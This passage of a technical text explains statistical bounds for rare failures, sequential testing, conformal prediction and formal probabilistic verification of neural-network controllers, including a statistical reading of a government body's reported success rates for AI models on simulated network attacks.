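If the failure probability $p$ is above the bound, the probability of $n$ clean runs is below $\delta$. An engineer who claims the bound after $n$ clean runs therefore makes a false claim with probability at most $\delta$, so the bound has confidence $1-\delta$. At 95% confidence the bound is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. An upper bound of 0.1% on the failure probability therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs, and a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million.

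Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra runs than tightening the bound on $p$. To support a bound of 0.1% on $p$, the engineer needs 2,995 clean runs at 95% confidence, 4,603 at 99% and 6,905 at 99.9%. Each tenfold reduction in $p$ takes ten times as many runs, which makes plain sampling impractical for very rare events.

One failure in 3,000 runs raises the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability from 0.1% to about 0.16%. A test that allows one failure and still keeps the limit at 0.1% needs 4,742 runs, and the engineer has to choose that number before starting.

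### Hoeffding's inequality and the Clopper-Pearson interval

When some runs fail, the natural estimate of $p$ is the observed failure rate $\hat p$. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off it can be:

$$\Pr\big[|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\big] \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs are enough for an error below $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$. An error of 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs, whatever the value of $p$.

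The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution of the number of failures. Its upper limit is the $p$ at which a count as low as the observed one would have probability $\delta/2$, and its lower limit is the $p$ at which a count as high would have that probability. For $k$ failures in $n$ runs, with $k$ strictly between 0 and $n$, the limits are

$$\big[\,B(\delta/2;\ k,\ n-k+1),\quad B(1-\delta/2;\ k+1,\ n-k)\,\big],$$

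where $B(q; a, b)$ is the $q$-quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. The zero-failure bound is the one-sided version for $k=0$.

For yes-or-no outcomes, Clopper-Pearson is better than Hoeffding. Hoeffding's formula only bounds the tail probabilities that Clopper-Pearson computes exactly, so Hoeffding's interval is never narrower. The difference is greatest when failures are rare. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the one-sided upper limit on the failure rate is 2.2% with Hoeffding and 0.1% with Clopper-Pearson. *What Are the Odds?* (2024) shows that the Clopper-Pearson interval is widest when about half the runs succeed. An engineer who plans for that worst case needs about 9,700 runs for an error of 0.01, roughly half as many as Hoeffding requires. Hoeffding is still useful for quick planning and for scores that can take any value between fixed limits, such as the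 share of a task completed, where the binomial distribution does not apply.

Many textbooks teach a third interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, which relies on a Gaussian approximation. If none of the samples fail, its width is zero, which wrongly implies that the system can never fail. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, reviewed tools that estimate probabilities from simulated runs and found that many use unsound intervals, often because of approximations like this one. Some popular intervals reach 95% coverage only on average over all possible values of $p$, and fall short for particular values.

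### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. A newer checkpoint of the same model completed it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

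AISI gave no intervals for these counts. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 7% to 65% for 3 of 10, and 26% to 88% for 6 of 10. These intervals overlap widely, but that doesn't rule out a real difference, so comparing the counts directly is better. If both checkpoints had the same success rate and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, a gap of three or more would occur 37% of the time by Fisher's exact test. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need roughly 42 attempts per checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

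The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one never did, which is further evidence that the newer one is stronger. A single success proves that a model can carry out the attack. The intervals describe success rates only under the test conditions, which included no active defenders and a limited token budget. AISI expects that larger budgets would improve the results.

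### What the confidence refers to

A 95% confidence level describes the test procedure, not a particular system. Suppose a company tests 1,000 systems that each fail on 0.2% of runs. If a system completes 3,000 runs without failure, the company certifies that its failure rate is at most 0.1%. On average, about 2.5 of these systems will pass by luck, and all of their certificates will be false. The procedure still meets its 95% confidence level because it wrongly certifies far fewer than 5% of the bad systems. To calculate the probability that a certified system meets the 0.1% limit, the company would also need to know what share of all the systems it tests meet that limit.

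By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the company wants 95% confidence that all 1,000 of its certificates are correct, it can therefore test each claim with $\delta = 0.05/1000$. The number of clean runs needed per system rises only from 2,995 to 9,899, because it depends on $\delta$ through its logarithm. The union bound does not require the claims to be independent, so the company can also use the same runs to check many requirements on one system.

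### Looking at the data early

Suppose the engineer plans 3,000 runs and sees one failure. She extends the test to 4,742 runs, sees no more failures and claims a failure probability of at most 0.1% under the one-failure rule. Each rule is valid by itself, but using both gives the system two chances to pass. If the true failure probability is just above 0.1%, the system passes the first test about 5% of the time and passes only after the extension about 2.6% of the time, so the risk of a false claim is 7.6%. A second extension, to 6,294 runs with two failures allowed, raises the risk to about 9%.

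Stopping as soon as an interval looks narrow enough causes the same problem. Budde and colleagues point out that the Clopper-Pearson interval becomes unsound if somebody recomputes it after every run and stops once it reaches a chosen width. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found a related error in six of seven earlier methods for Markov decision processes, which are Markov chains in which an agent chooses an action in each state. These methods sample, compute bounds and sample again if the bounds are too wide, but they use the full error allowance $\delta$ in every round. The average of $n$ random outcomes leaves any band around the true value with width proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ infinitely often as $n$ grows, so someone who keeps sampling and recomputing the interval will eventually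 get one that excludes the true value.

The simplest repair is to divide $\delta$ among the planned looks. A more efficient one treats the test as a series of bets against the hypothesis that $p$ is at least 0.001. The engineer starts with a capital of 1. She multiplies it by $0.9999/0.999$, about 1.0009, after each clean run and by 0.1 after each failure. If $p$ is exactly 0.001, the expected factor is

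$$0.999 \cdot \frac{0.9999}{0.999} + 0.001 \cdot 0.1 = 1,$$

and if $p$ is larger, the expected factor is below 1. So if the hypothesis is true, the capital does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that it *ever* reaches 20 to 1 in 20. The engineer may check after every run and claim $p < 0.001$ as soon as her capital reaches 20.

The test takes 3,327 failure-free runs, only 11% more than the fixed plan. A failure doesn't end the test, but making up for it takes about 2,560 additional failure-free runs. The factors assume that a good system fails about once in 10,000 runs. The tester can validly choose other factors before seeing the data, but this changes the number of runs needed.

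Testing every possible value of $p$ this way, and keeping the values not yet rejected, gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all contain the true value. Kueffner and colleagues built several kinds of confidence sequence into a tool for Markov decision processes. The tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best, though part of that gain came from other changes, including a new way of choosing where to sample.

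### SAVER: sampling a network's outputs

*SAVER* takes sampled outputs from a network or simulator and a set of safe outputs, and computes each output's signed distance to the edge of that set, which is negative inside and positive outside. It does not analyse the network's weights, so the same code works for a whole control system. If the outputs fail the requirement, it also calculates how far to enlarge the safe set.

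It gives two ways to choose the number of samples. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality bounds the error of the entire distribution curve of distances, using the same sample-size formula as Hoeffding. The scenario method takes the largest distance in the sample as the new limit. For a requirement of 99.9% at 99.9% confidence, DKW with an error of 0.001 needed 3,800,452 samples, and the scenario method needed 12,510. DKW needed more mostly because it estimates the full curve, while the scenario method supports a single limit. With the zero-failure bound, 6,905 samples are enough to justify the same limit.

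One example uses TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images. In the simulation, the aircraft starts 5 metres from the centreline, and every pixel of the images has Gaussian noise. After travelling 100 metres, the aircraft must be within 1 metre of the centreline with probability at least 0.9. The tool reported that it did not meet this requirement, based on 381 runs that took two hours. The tool then enlarged the limit to 1.9 metres with DKW and 2.25 metres with the scenario method.

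Under the scenario method, the tool withholds a certificate after a single bad run, but that run doesn't prove that the requirement is false. A system that fails 5% of the time meets a 90% requirement, yet it has a 99.8% chance of failing at least once in the 126 runs the method required here. The tool sets the DKW limit where 90% of the *observed* distances are acceptable. With the chosen error of 0.1, the true share could be as low as 80%, so the 1.9-metre limit does not guarantee the required 90%.

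### PT-LiRPA: sampling inside the network

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) presents PT-LiRPA, which uses sampling to speed up worst-case verification. The method checks whether a classifier gives the right answer for every input within a small distance of a given image. Methods like CROWN first need a range for every neuron's incoming sum, and these ranges become too wide in deep networks. PT-LiRPA instead runs the network on random inputs from the region, uses the smallest and largest sums from these runs as each neuron's range, and then computes linear bounds as usual.

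On a toy network with two inputs, the exact output range is −33 to 18.9. CROWN gives −42 to 24.3, or −34.4 to 24.2 when it uses sampled ranges. Sampling makes the lower bound much tighter, but the samples may have missed the most extreme inputs.

The weaker of the paper's two guarantees allows the bounds to be wrong on a small fraction $1-R$ of the region. It uses a formula by Wilks that gives confidence $1-R^n$ from $n$ samples, which is the zero-failure bound in another form. The formula is correct for one end of a range but overstates the confidence for both ends together. With a single sample, for example, the range is one point and usually contains almost none of the other inputs, yet the formula still assigns it some confidence. Covering 99.9% of inputs at both ends with 99% confidence takes about 6,640 samples per neuron, rather than the 4,603 the formula gives.

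The stronger guarantee is meant to cover every input in the region. PT-LiRPA uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, to calculate a margin from the spacing of the most extreme samples. It widens each range by this margin, then applies the union bound over all neurons. However, the theory describes the limit of infinitely many samples, and the method estimates the shape of the tail from the data. The stated confidence therefore depends on approximations that no finite sample can verify. In the toy example, one neuron can reach 7, but its estimated upper limit is 6.99 even with the margin. The final output bounds were still correct.

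A network's Lipschitz constant limits how quickly its output can change. If the constant is known, it can give a rigorous margin, but Marzari and colleagues note that this bound can become too loose to be useful when the network has many inputs. Without some such assumption, random samples cannot rule out a tiny region of bad inputs.

In experiments with 350,000 samples and ten images per network, PT-LiRPA certified image changes up to 3.62 times as large as those CROWN certified, at a stated confidence of 99%. On a three-layer digit classifier, the average certified change was 0.067 per pixel with PT-LiRPA and 0.031 with CROWN. Compared with newer worst-case methods, PT-LiRPA certified changes 1.4 to 1.9 times as large.

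The stated confidence is hard to reconcile with another of the paper's results. For a network with 1,024 neurons, the union bound requires an error probability of about five in a million at each end of each range, or about 99.999% confidence per neuron. But in a separate test on a digit classifier, the sampled ranges gave looser bounds than a newer version of CROWN once the confidence per neuron exceeded 99.5%. Until this discrepancy is explained, the certified sizes are best read as strong estimates.

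### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to put a margin around a new prediction. It works with any predictor, but a poor one gets a wide margin. It assumes only exchangeability, which means that the past cases and the new one are equally likely to have occurred in any order. Independent draws from the same distribution satisfy this assumption, but a change in the weather between calibration and use can violate it.

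The method takes $n$ cases that played no part in training and gives each a score, such as the distance between prediction and outcome. For a coverage of $1-\alpha$, it sorts the scores and picks the one at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

Suppose nine test flights landed 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 14 metres from their predicted landing points. For 80% coverage, $k$ is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, and the eighth-smallest error is 9 metres. The next flight will land within 9 metres of its predicted point with probability at least 0.8, because its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, and in eight of them it is within the margin. For 95% coverage, the engineer needs at least 19 flights, since with fewer, $k$ would be larger than the number of recorded errors.

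A margin for a predicted trajectory must hold at every step. The controller of the noisy plant from earlier steers the state back to 0, so we might predict that the state will stay at 0 for ten steps. A band of ±0.33 around that prediction contains the state 90% of the time at any one step, but contains all ten states only 35% of the time. Conformal prediction covers the whole trajectory at once if the score is the largest error at any step. With many calibration runs, the 90% band approaches ±0.51, and the engineer does not need to know that the noise is Gaussian.

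The rule also applies to the end point of a more realistic trajectory in the TaxiNet simulations. If the aircraft is predicted to reach the centreline, the score is its distance from that line, and the largest score in at least 126 runs was 2.25 metres. The next run will therefore end within 2.25 metres of the centreline with probability at least 126/127, or 99.2%. *SAVER* gives only 90% for the same limit, but with 99.9% confidence. The conformal figure is higher because it averages over all the sets of runs the simulator might have produced, including unlucky ones whose limit is too low. In the landing example, nine flights have a 5% chance of producing a margin whose true coverage is below 57%.

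Coverage, like the average form of a requirement, averages over different kinds of cases. If 90% of flights take place in calm air and 10% in gusts, a margin that covers every calm flight and no gusty one has 90% coverage. Conformal methods for text have the same limitation when some prompts are harder than others. Calibrating on gusty flights alone would fix the problem for gusts, but 90% coverage would then require at least nine gusty flights. An engineer who also wants to separate day from night or full tanks from empty ones will need at least nine flights for every combination.

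## Neural controllers checked as finite Markov models

An engineer who has the policy's weights and equations for the plant can compute sound bounds on the probability of failure. These bounds hold for every starting state in a region, including those not tried in test flights.

The policy and the plant form a closed loop, because each action changes the network's next input. Badings (2025), in *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems*, describes such loops by a rule of the form

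$$x_{t+1} = f\big(x_t,\ \pi(x_t),\ w_t\big),$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $\pi$ the policy, $u_t = \pi(x_t)$ the action and $w_t$ the noise. The noise values are independent and share one distribution, so the loop is again a Markov chain, but with infinitely many states.

Let $V_k(x)$ be the probability that a run from $x$ enters the failure set within $k$ steps. $V_0$ is 1 inside that set and 0 outside. For any $x$ outside it,

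$$V_k(x) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[V_{k-1}(f(x, \pi(x), w))\big].$$

This equation is exact, but a program would have to solve it at every point of a continuous space, which is generally intractable. Probabilistic model checkers, the programs that calculate such probabilities, need a finite list of states.

### From cells to probability intervals

The usual way to get a finite set of states is to divide the state space into cells and treat each cell as one state. A worst-case verifier then finds every action the policy can take in a cell, and the plant model bounds the probability of moving from that cell to each of the others.

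Suppose the plant is again $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t$, with noise of standard deviation 0.2 and safe states between −1 and 1, and the policy can choose −0.5, 0 or 0.5. If the verifier proves that the policy picks −0.5 everywhere in the cell from 0.4 to 0.6, then $x_t + u_t$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1 for every state in that cell. The next state falls in the cell from −0.1 to 0.1 with probability between 0.341 and 0.383, and it is unsafe with probability between $5.7 \times 10^{-7}$ and $3.4 \times 10^{-6}$.

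If the verifier cannot rule out the action 0 near the cell's left edge, the model has to include that action for the whole cell. Taking the action 0 from 0.6 leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.023, almost 7,000 times the earlier limit. If the cell is split at 0.45 and the policy provably picks −0.5 to the right of the split, the worst-case probability falls to 0.003, which is the probability for the action 0 from 0.45.

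The result is an interval Markov decision process, which has finitely many states and one or more choices in each state. Each choice has an interval for the probability of moving to each state. The true probabilities can be any values in these intervals that add up to 1. The choices represent uncertainty about where the system's state is within the cell, rather than an agent's decisions.

For Gaussian noise, the limits of the transition probability intervals come from a formula. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) builds them from sampled trajectories for linear systems and from Lipschitz constants for nonlinear ones. The Lipschitz method overestimates the set of reachable states, so it can include transitions that never occur in the data, and the intervals for those transitions start at zero. Any bound computed from sampled intervals is only a statistical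 guarantee.

### Value iteration with upper and lower limits

Value iteration applies the equation for $V_k$ to cells, one step at a time. For an upper limit on the probability of failure, it takes the worst choice and the worst probabilities that the intervals allow:

$$\overline V_k(c) = \max_{a}\ \max_{p \in P(c,a)}\ \sum_{c'} p(c')\,\overline V_{k-1}(c').$$

To compute the inner maximum, the program gives every successor cell its lowest allowed probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous cells first, up to their upper limits. Replacing both maxima with minima gives the lower limit.

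Suppose the system has a single safe cell, and at each step it fails with a probability between 0.005 and 0.015 and otherwise stays in the cell. The upper limit on the probability of failure within $k$ steps satisfies $\overline V_k = 0.015 + 0.985\,\overline V_{k-1}$, which gives $1 - 0.985^{k}$. The lower limit is $1 - 0.995^{k}$. The probability of failure within 20 steps is therefore between 9.5% and 26.1%, even if the failure rate changes from step to step. The system meets a requirement of at most 30% and violates one of at most 5%. A requirement of at most 20% falls between the two limits, so checking it requires narrower intervals, which usually means smaller cells.

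A cell that only partly overlaps the failure set must count as failed for the upper limit and as safe for the lower one. For the lower limit, it is also wrong to minimize over the probabilities while still taking the worst choice, because the real state may not be in the part of the cell that choice belongs to.

### Bacci and Parker's policies

Researchers had used finite models for noisy continuous systems before, but without neural network controllers. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) applied the idea to networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The policies are deterministic, and the randomness comes from faulty actuators, which in the experiments carry out each action twice with probability 0.2. Since this probability is the same in every state, the model needs no probability intervals. The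 paper's program, MOSAIC, splits each box of states by branch and bound until the network picks the same action throughout a piece, then uses interval arithmetic to find where the system can go next from that piece.

MOSAIC was tested on a pendulum and a cartpole (a pole balanced on a moving cart), each controlled by a network with three layers of 64 neurons. For a horizon of seven steps, the pendulum took about 50 minutes and up to 160,000 abstract states, and the cartpole took about 30 minutes and up to 75,000. MOSAIC returned a map of upper bounds over the starting states. Some regions had a bound of zero, and refining the pendulum model enlarged the safe area.

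A randomized policy is harder, because the network outputs a probability for each action and these probabilities vary within a region. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) therefore bounds them with intervals. It uses mixed-integer linear programming, an exact optimization method, to find each action's highest and lowest scores in a region. An action's probability is largest when its own score is highest and the others are lowest. The printed formula uses 1 minus the others' lowest scores, which is presumably a misprint, because with two actions that both score 0 it would cap a probability of 0.5 at 0.27. If an action's probability varies too much within a region, the program samples 1,000 points there and uses them to estimate which cut gives the best separation.

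The table gives the tightest bound for each problem, with the shortest run that reached it. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons.

| Problem | Steps | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, small start region | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Bouncing ball, large start region | 20 | 0 | 33 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 7 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | 0.057 | 69 |

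These horizons were typically the longest for which the analysis finished within three hours. The bounds also depend heavily on the shape of the regions. For the large start region of the bouncing ball, octagons gave a bound of zero, while rectangles gave 0.63 in about the same time. Much of that 0.63 came from a shortcut that merges a new region into any earlier one that contains it. Without the shortcut, rectangles gave 0.006 but took 91 minutes.

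Bacci and Parker report only upper bounds, so a value like 0.057 may reflect a risky policy or a coarse model. Their plants are also deterministic. The policy chooses its action at random, but that action has a fixed effect.

### Aircraft that do not follow orders exactly

Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, model the plant as stochastic. Their networks, loosely modelled on the ACAS X family of collision avoidance systems, output an instruction for the pilot to climb, descend or do nothing. After an instruction to climb or descend, the aircraft accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time, and the intruder takes one of three accelerations at random. A collision here means a near miss, in which the two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically.

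Each action has finitely many outcomes with known probabilities, so the only uncertainty is where each outcome leads. The same outcome can lead from different points in a cell to different cells, and the program assigns its full probability to the most dangerous of them. It splits the starting cell when those cells differ too much in risk. The next table shows the effect on a reduced problem with a fixed descent rate for the intruder, 40 seconds before the aircraft meet.

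| Cells | Model-checking time | Upper bound on collision |
|---|---|---|
| 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

Every row uses the same network, so the drop from 1.0 to 0.0268 comes entirely from the finer model. In the first row, most cells already had a single possible advisory, but the program had not yet split any cells based on where the aircraft could go next.

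For the full problem, the bound was 0.0605 over all starting states and took about ten days to compute on nine processor cores. It holds for the assumed accelerations, but real pilots may behave differently. An early run also exposed an error in the code that generated the policy.

### Planning problems without a time limit

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state in any number of steps. This is possible because the states consist of bounded integers, so the state space is finite, though far too large to list. Some actions have several possible effects with unknown probabilities, and the bound assumes the worst of these.

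The program groups states by predicates instead of boxes. Predicates are yes-or-no conditions such as $x + y \le 1$, and all states with the same answers form one abstract state. The program starts with a single predicate that separates unsafe states from the rest, and computes the highest failure probability in this crude model. If that probability is within the required limit, the policy is safe. Otherwise, the program collects the most probable paths to failure until their total probability exceeds the limit, then checks whether these paths are real.

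A path may be impossible in the actual system, or the network may choose a different action partway through. Even if two paths are real and have probability 0.1 each, they give a failure probability of 0.2 only if both can begin in the same starting state. Every false alarm produces new predicates that separate the states involved, and the search starts again. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) had criticized an earlier, non-probabilistic version because users had to supply the predicates themselves.

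The test problems were stacking blocks that may fall on the table, sliding tiles in an 8-puzzle, and driving a truck that may drop packages. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. In 16 of 32 cases, the program narrowed the failure probability to a range at most 0.05 wide within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. On the problem with four blocks, the range was 0.17 to 0.19 after about two hours for a network with 64 neurons per layer, and 0.37 to 0.41 after 18 seconds for one with 16.

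In ten of the 16 finished cases, the program proved that the policy fails with probability at least 0.95 from some starting state. The lowest upper bound in any case was the 0.19 just mentioned, so the program found no policy that an engineer would call safe. The narrow ranges show that the policies on these tasks are the cause, not loose bounds. All four truck cases and most of the 8-puzzle cases ended with a range from 0.1 to 1, which is too wide to be very informative.

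Vinzent and colleagues also translated the networks into the input languages of five general model checkers, including PRISM and Storm. The checkers ran out of time or memory on every case except one, which Storm solved in 180 seconds and the new program in less than 80. When a problem has few enough states to list, a simpler approach is to run the network in each reachable state and give the resulting Markov chain to a model checker. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) presents a method for randomized policies that does not depend on the network's architecture.

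### Simulation as the cheaper alternative

Statistical model checking runs the closed loop many times, counts the failures and applies the sampling bounds from the previous section. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) describes Deep Statistical Model Checking, in which a Markov decision process represents the task and the trained network supplies the actions. The method's test case was a driving problem in which the car had to reach a goal quickly without hitting a wall.

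Running the whole loop also reveals mistakes that barely affect the usual accuracy scores. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives the example of a policy for crossing a frozen lake that agrees with an expert in every state but one, where it steps towards a hole. Its accuracy is almost perfect, but if most routes pass through that state, most runs end in the hole.

Katz and colleagues compared their bounds with 1,000 simulations from various starting points. Both methods put the danger in the same places, but model checking gave a slightly larger high-risk region. For two aircraft in level flight, the proven bound 40 seconds ahead was 0.0473. As the time to the encounter varied, the proven bound stayed close to the simulated estimate and never fell below it. Katz and colleagues don't report how long the simulations took, but each encounter takes only 40 steps of a small network, so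 1,000 should take seconds or minutes on an ordinary computer, compared with ten days for the proof.

For one fixed starting state, 49 runs without a collision would support the limit of 0.0605 with 95% confidence. The proof covers all starting states. Its highest bound is for a cell where both aircraft are descending fast and the intruder is about 660 feet below. A uniformly random starting state would fall in that cell about once in 134 million draws, though neighbouring cells are probably almost as risky. Simulation with random starting states gives the average form of the guarantee, while the finite model gives a bound for each starting state.

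### Dimension and horizon

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, just as the number of boxes does with the number of inputs. At 100 cells per axis, a plant with six state variables needs a trillion cells. Splitting cells only where finer resolution matters can reduce this number. In the reduced aircraft problem, Katz and colleagues used about 5% of the 236 million cells that a uniform grid would need. The number still grows exponentially in the worst case, and they write that the method will not scale well to controllers that take images as input.

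A longer horizon at first widens the gap between the limits. In the example with a failure rate between 0.005 and 0.015 per step, the gap is 17 percentage points after 20 steps and 34 after 60. It peaks at 39 points after 109 steps, then shrinks only because both limits approach 1.

Cells cause a further loss because the finite model does not record where in a cell the state is. Suppose a vehicle moves 5 centimetres closer to the middle of a road at every step, and the cells are 10 centimetres wide. From the cell between 80 and 90 centimetres, it can reach any position between 75 and 85, which includes part of the same cell. A real vehicle leaves the cell after at most two steps, but in the model it may stay forever. If that cell carries a 1% risk per step and the rest of the road is safe, the true risk is at most 2%, but the upper limit includes the 1% risk at every step and reaches 63%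 after 100 steps. With no time limit it reaches 100%, so proofs for unlimited runs of such systems usually rely on a supermartingale certificate.

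## Certificates for neural controllers with continuous noise

A supermartingale certificate is a function $V$ that assigns a number $V(x)$ to each state $x$, rather than one bound to a whole cell. The number is low where runs start, high in the unsafe region, and falls on average at every step between them. For the vehicle on the road, $V$ could be the distance to the middle, which falls by 5 centimetres per step on average. Noise can temporarily raise $V$, but the probability that $V$ ever reaches the unsafe level has an upper bound that does not grow with time.

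In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) introduced a certificate for reach-avoid requirements. Under such a requirement, the system must, from every initial state, have probability at least $p$ of reaching a target set without first entering an unsafe set. The certificate combines two older tools: stochastic barrier functions, which bound the probability of entering an unsafe set, and ranking supermartingales, which prove that a system reaches a target with probability 1.

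### The four conditions

A reach-avoid supermartingale for a threshold $p < 1$ is a continuous function $V$ of the state that meets four conditions:

1. $V(x) \ge 0$ for every state.
2. $V(x) \le 1$ for every initial state.
3. $V(x) \ge 1/(1-p)$ for every unsafe state.
4. There is a fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, at every state outside the target with $V(x) \le 1/(1-p)$,

$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[V(f(x, \pi(x), w))\big] \le V(x) - \varepsilon.$$

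For $p = 0.99$, $V$ must be at least 100 on the unsafe states. For $p = 1$, it would have to be infinite there, so the method cannot prove safety with probability 1. The fourth condition covers only one step, but the four conditions together give a guarantee about whole runs.

### The proof, through Ville's inequality

Let $L = 1/(1-p)$. We stop a run from an initial state as soon as it enters the target or $V$ reaches $L$. Let $M_t$ be the value of $V$ after $t$ steps, held at its last value once the run has stopped.

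Until the run stops, each step lowers the expected value of $V$ by at least $\varepsilon$. Since $V$ starts at 1 or less and cannot go below 0, the run stops with probability 1, and the expected number of steps before stopping is at most $1/\varepsilon$.

Next, let $q_n$ be the probability that $V$ reaches $L$ within $n$ steps. The runs that do so keep a value of at least $L$, and all other runs have a value of at least 0, so the expected value of $M_n$ is at least $L q_n$. It is also at most the starting value, because $M_t$ never rises on average. Hence

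$$L\,q_n \le \mathbb{E}[M_n] \le M_0 \le 1, \qquad q_n \le \frac{1}{L} = 1 - p.$$

The limit is the same for every $n$, so it also holds for runs of unlimited length. This is Ville's inequality, which states that if a non-negative quantity starts at $M_0$ and never rises on average, the probability that it ever reaches $L$ is at most $M_0/L$. The betting test for failure rates used the same inequality, with the engineer's capital in place of $V$.

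So with probability at least $p$, the run stops while $V$ is still below $L$, which means it has entered the target. It cannot have visited an unsafe state on the way, because $V$ is at least $L$ on every unsafe state.

### A controller with two neurons

Take the plant $x' = x + u + w$, where $w$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. The policy is a network with two ReLU neurons,

$$u = -0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

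which equals $-0.5x$. Runs start with $|x|$ at most 1, the unsafe states begin at $|x| = 10$, and the target is $|x| \le 0.12$. The closed loop is $x' = 0.5x + w$.

Try $V(x) = x^2$. The average of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance, so

$$\mathbb{E}[V(x')] = 0.25x^2 + 0.01, \qquad V(x) - \mathbb{E}[V(x')] = 0.75x^2 - 0.01.$$

At the edge of the target the fall is $0.0108 - 0.01 = 0.0008$, and it is larger farther out, so the fourth condition holds with $\varepsilon = 0.0008$. $V$ is never negative, is at most 1 on the initial states, and is at least 100 on the unsafe ones. The controller therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 99%. The bound is tighter for some starting states. At $x = 0.5$, for example, $V$ is 0.25, so the failure probability is at most 0.25%.

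The 99% bound is still very loose. To become unsafe in one step from $x = 1$, the system would need a noise value of at least 9.5, which is 95 standard deviations. Ville's inequality uses only the average of $V$, so the bound must also cover a process that jumps to 100 in one run out of a hundred and drops to 0 in the rest, which is not how Gaussian noise behaves. The bound also uses only the fact that the expected value of $V$ does not rise, although from $x = 1$ it drops to 0.26 in a single step. The time limit is loose too, since the proof gives an average of at most 1,250 steps before the run stops, and the real average from $x = 1$ is about four.

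Worst-case verification fails on this controller for the same reason as on the earlier Gaussian plant. Cutting the noise off at ±0.5, or five standard deviations, guarantees that no run becomes unsafe, because $|x|$ then never rises above 1. It does not guarantee that every run reaches the target, because noise of exactly 0.5 at every step would keep $x$ at 1 forever. That guarantee would require a cutoff below 0.06, which the real noise exceeds in magnitude more than half the time.

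The guarantee has no time limit, but it applies only until the system reaches the target. Like the earlier plant, this one is certain to fail if it runs forever, so no certificate can prove permanent safety. But $x^2$ rises by at most 0.01 per step on average, so adding 0.01 to $V$ for each step left in a limited period gives a quantity that never rises on average. Ville's inequality then bounds the probability of failure in the 1,000 steps after arrival by about 10%.

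### The learner-verifier loop

For a nonlinear plant and a larger policy, nobody can guess $V$ by hand. Žikelić and colleagues represent it as a second neural network and search for it with two programs that take turns:

1. The learner trains $V$, and usually the policy as well, to meet the conditions on a finite set of states.
2. The verifier lays a grid over the state space and checks the conditions there with a safety margin.
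3. If some grid points fail, the verifier adds them to the learner's training set as counterexamples, makes the grid finer, and the loop starts again.
4. If no point fails, $V$ is a valid certificate. If time runs out first, the program returns "unknown".

The learner only proposes candidates, so it can safely estimate expected values from random noise samples. The verifier splits the range of the noise into small pieces, bounds $V$ on each piece with interval arithmetic, and weights these bounds by the probabilities of the pieces. This gives a sound bound on the expected value because it uses no samples.

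The margin covers the states between grid points. If $V$, the plant and the policy have Lipschitz constants $L_V$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$, then moving the state by a distance $\tau$ changes the expected fall of $V$ by at most $\tau K$, where

$$K = L_V\,\big(L_f(L_\pi + 1) + 1\big).$$

When every state lies within $\tau$ of a grid point, it is enough for $V$ to fall by more than $\tau K$ at each grid point.

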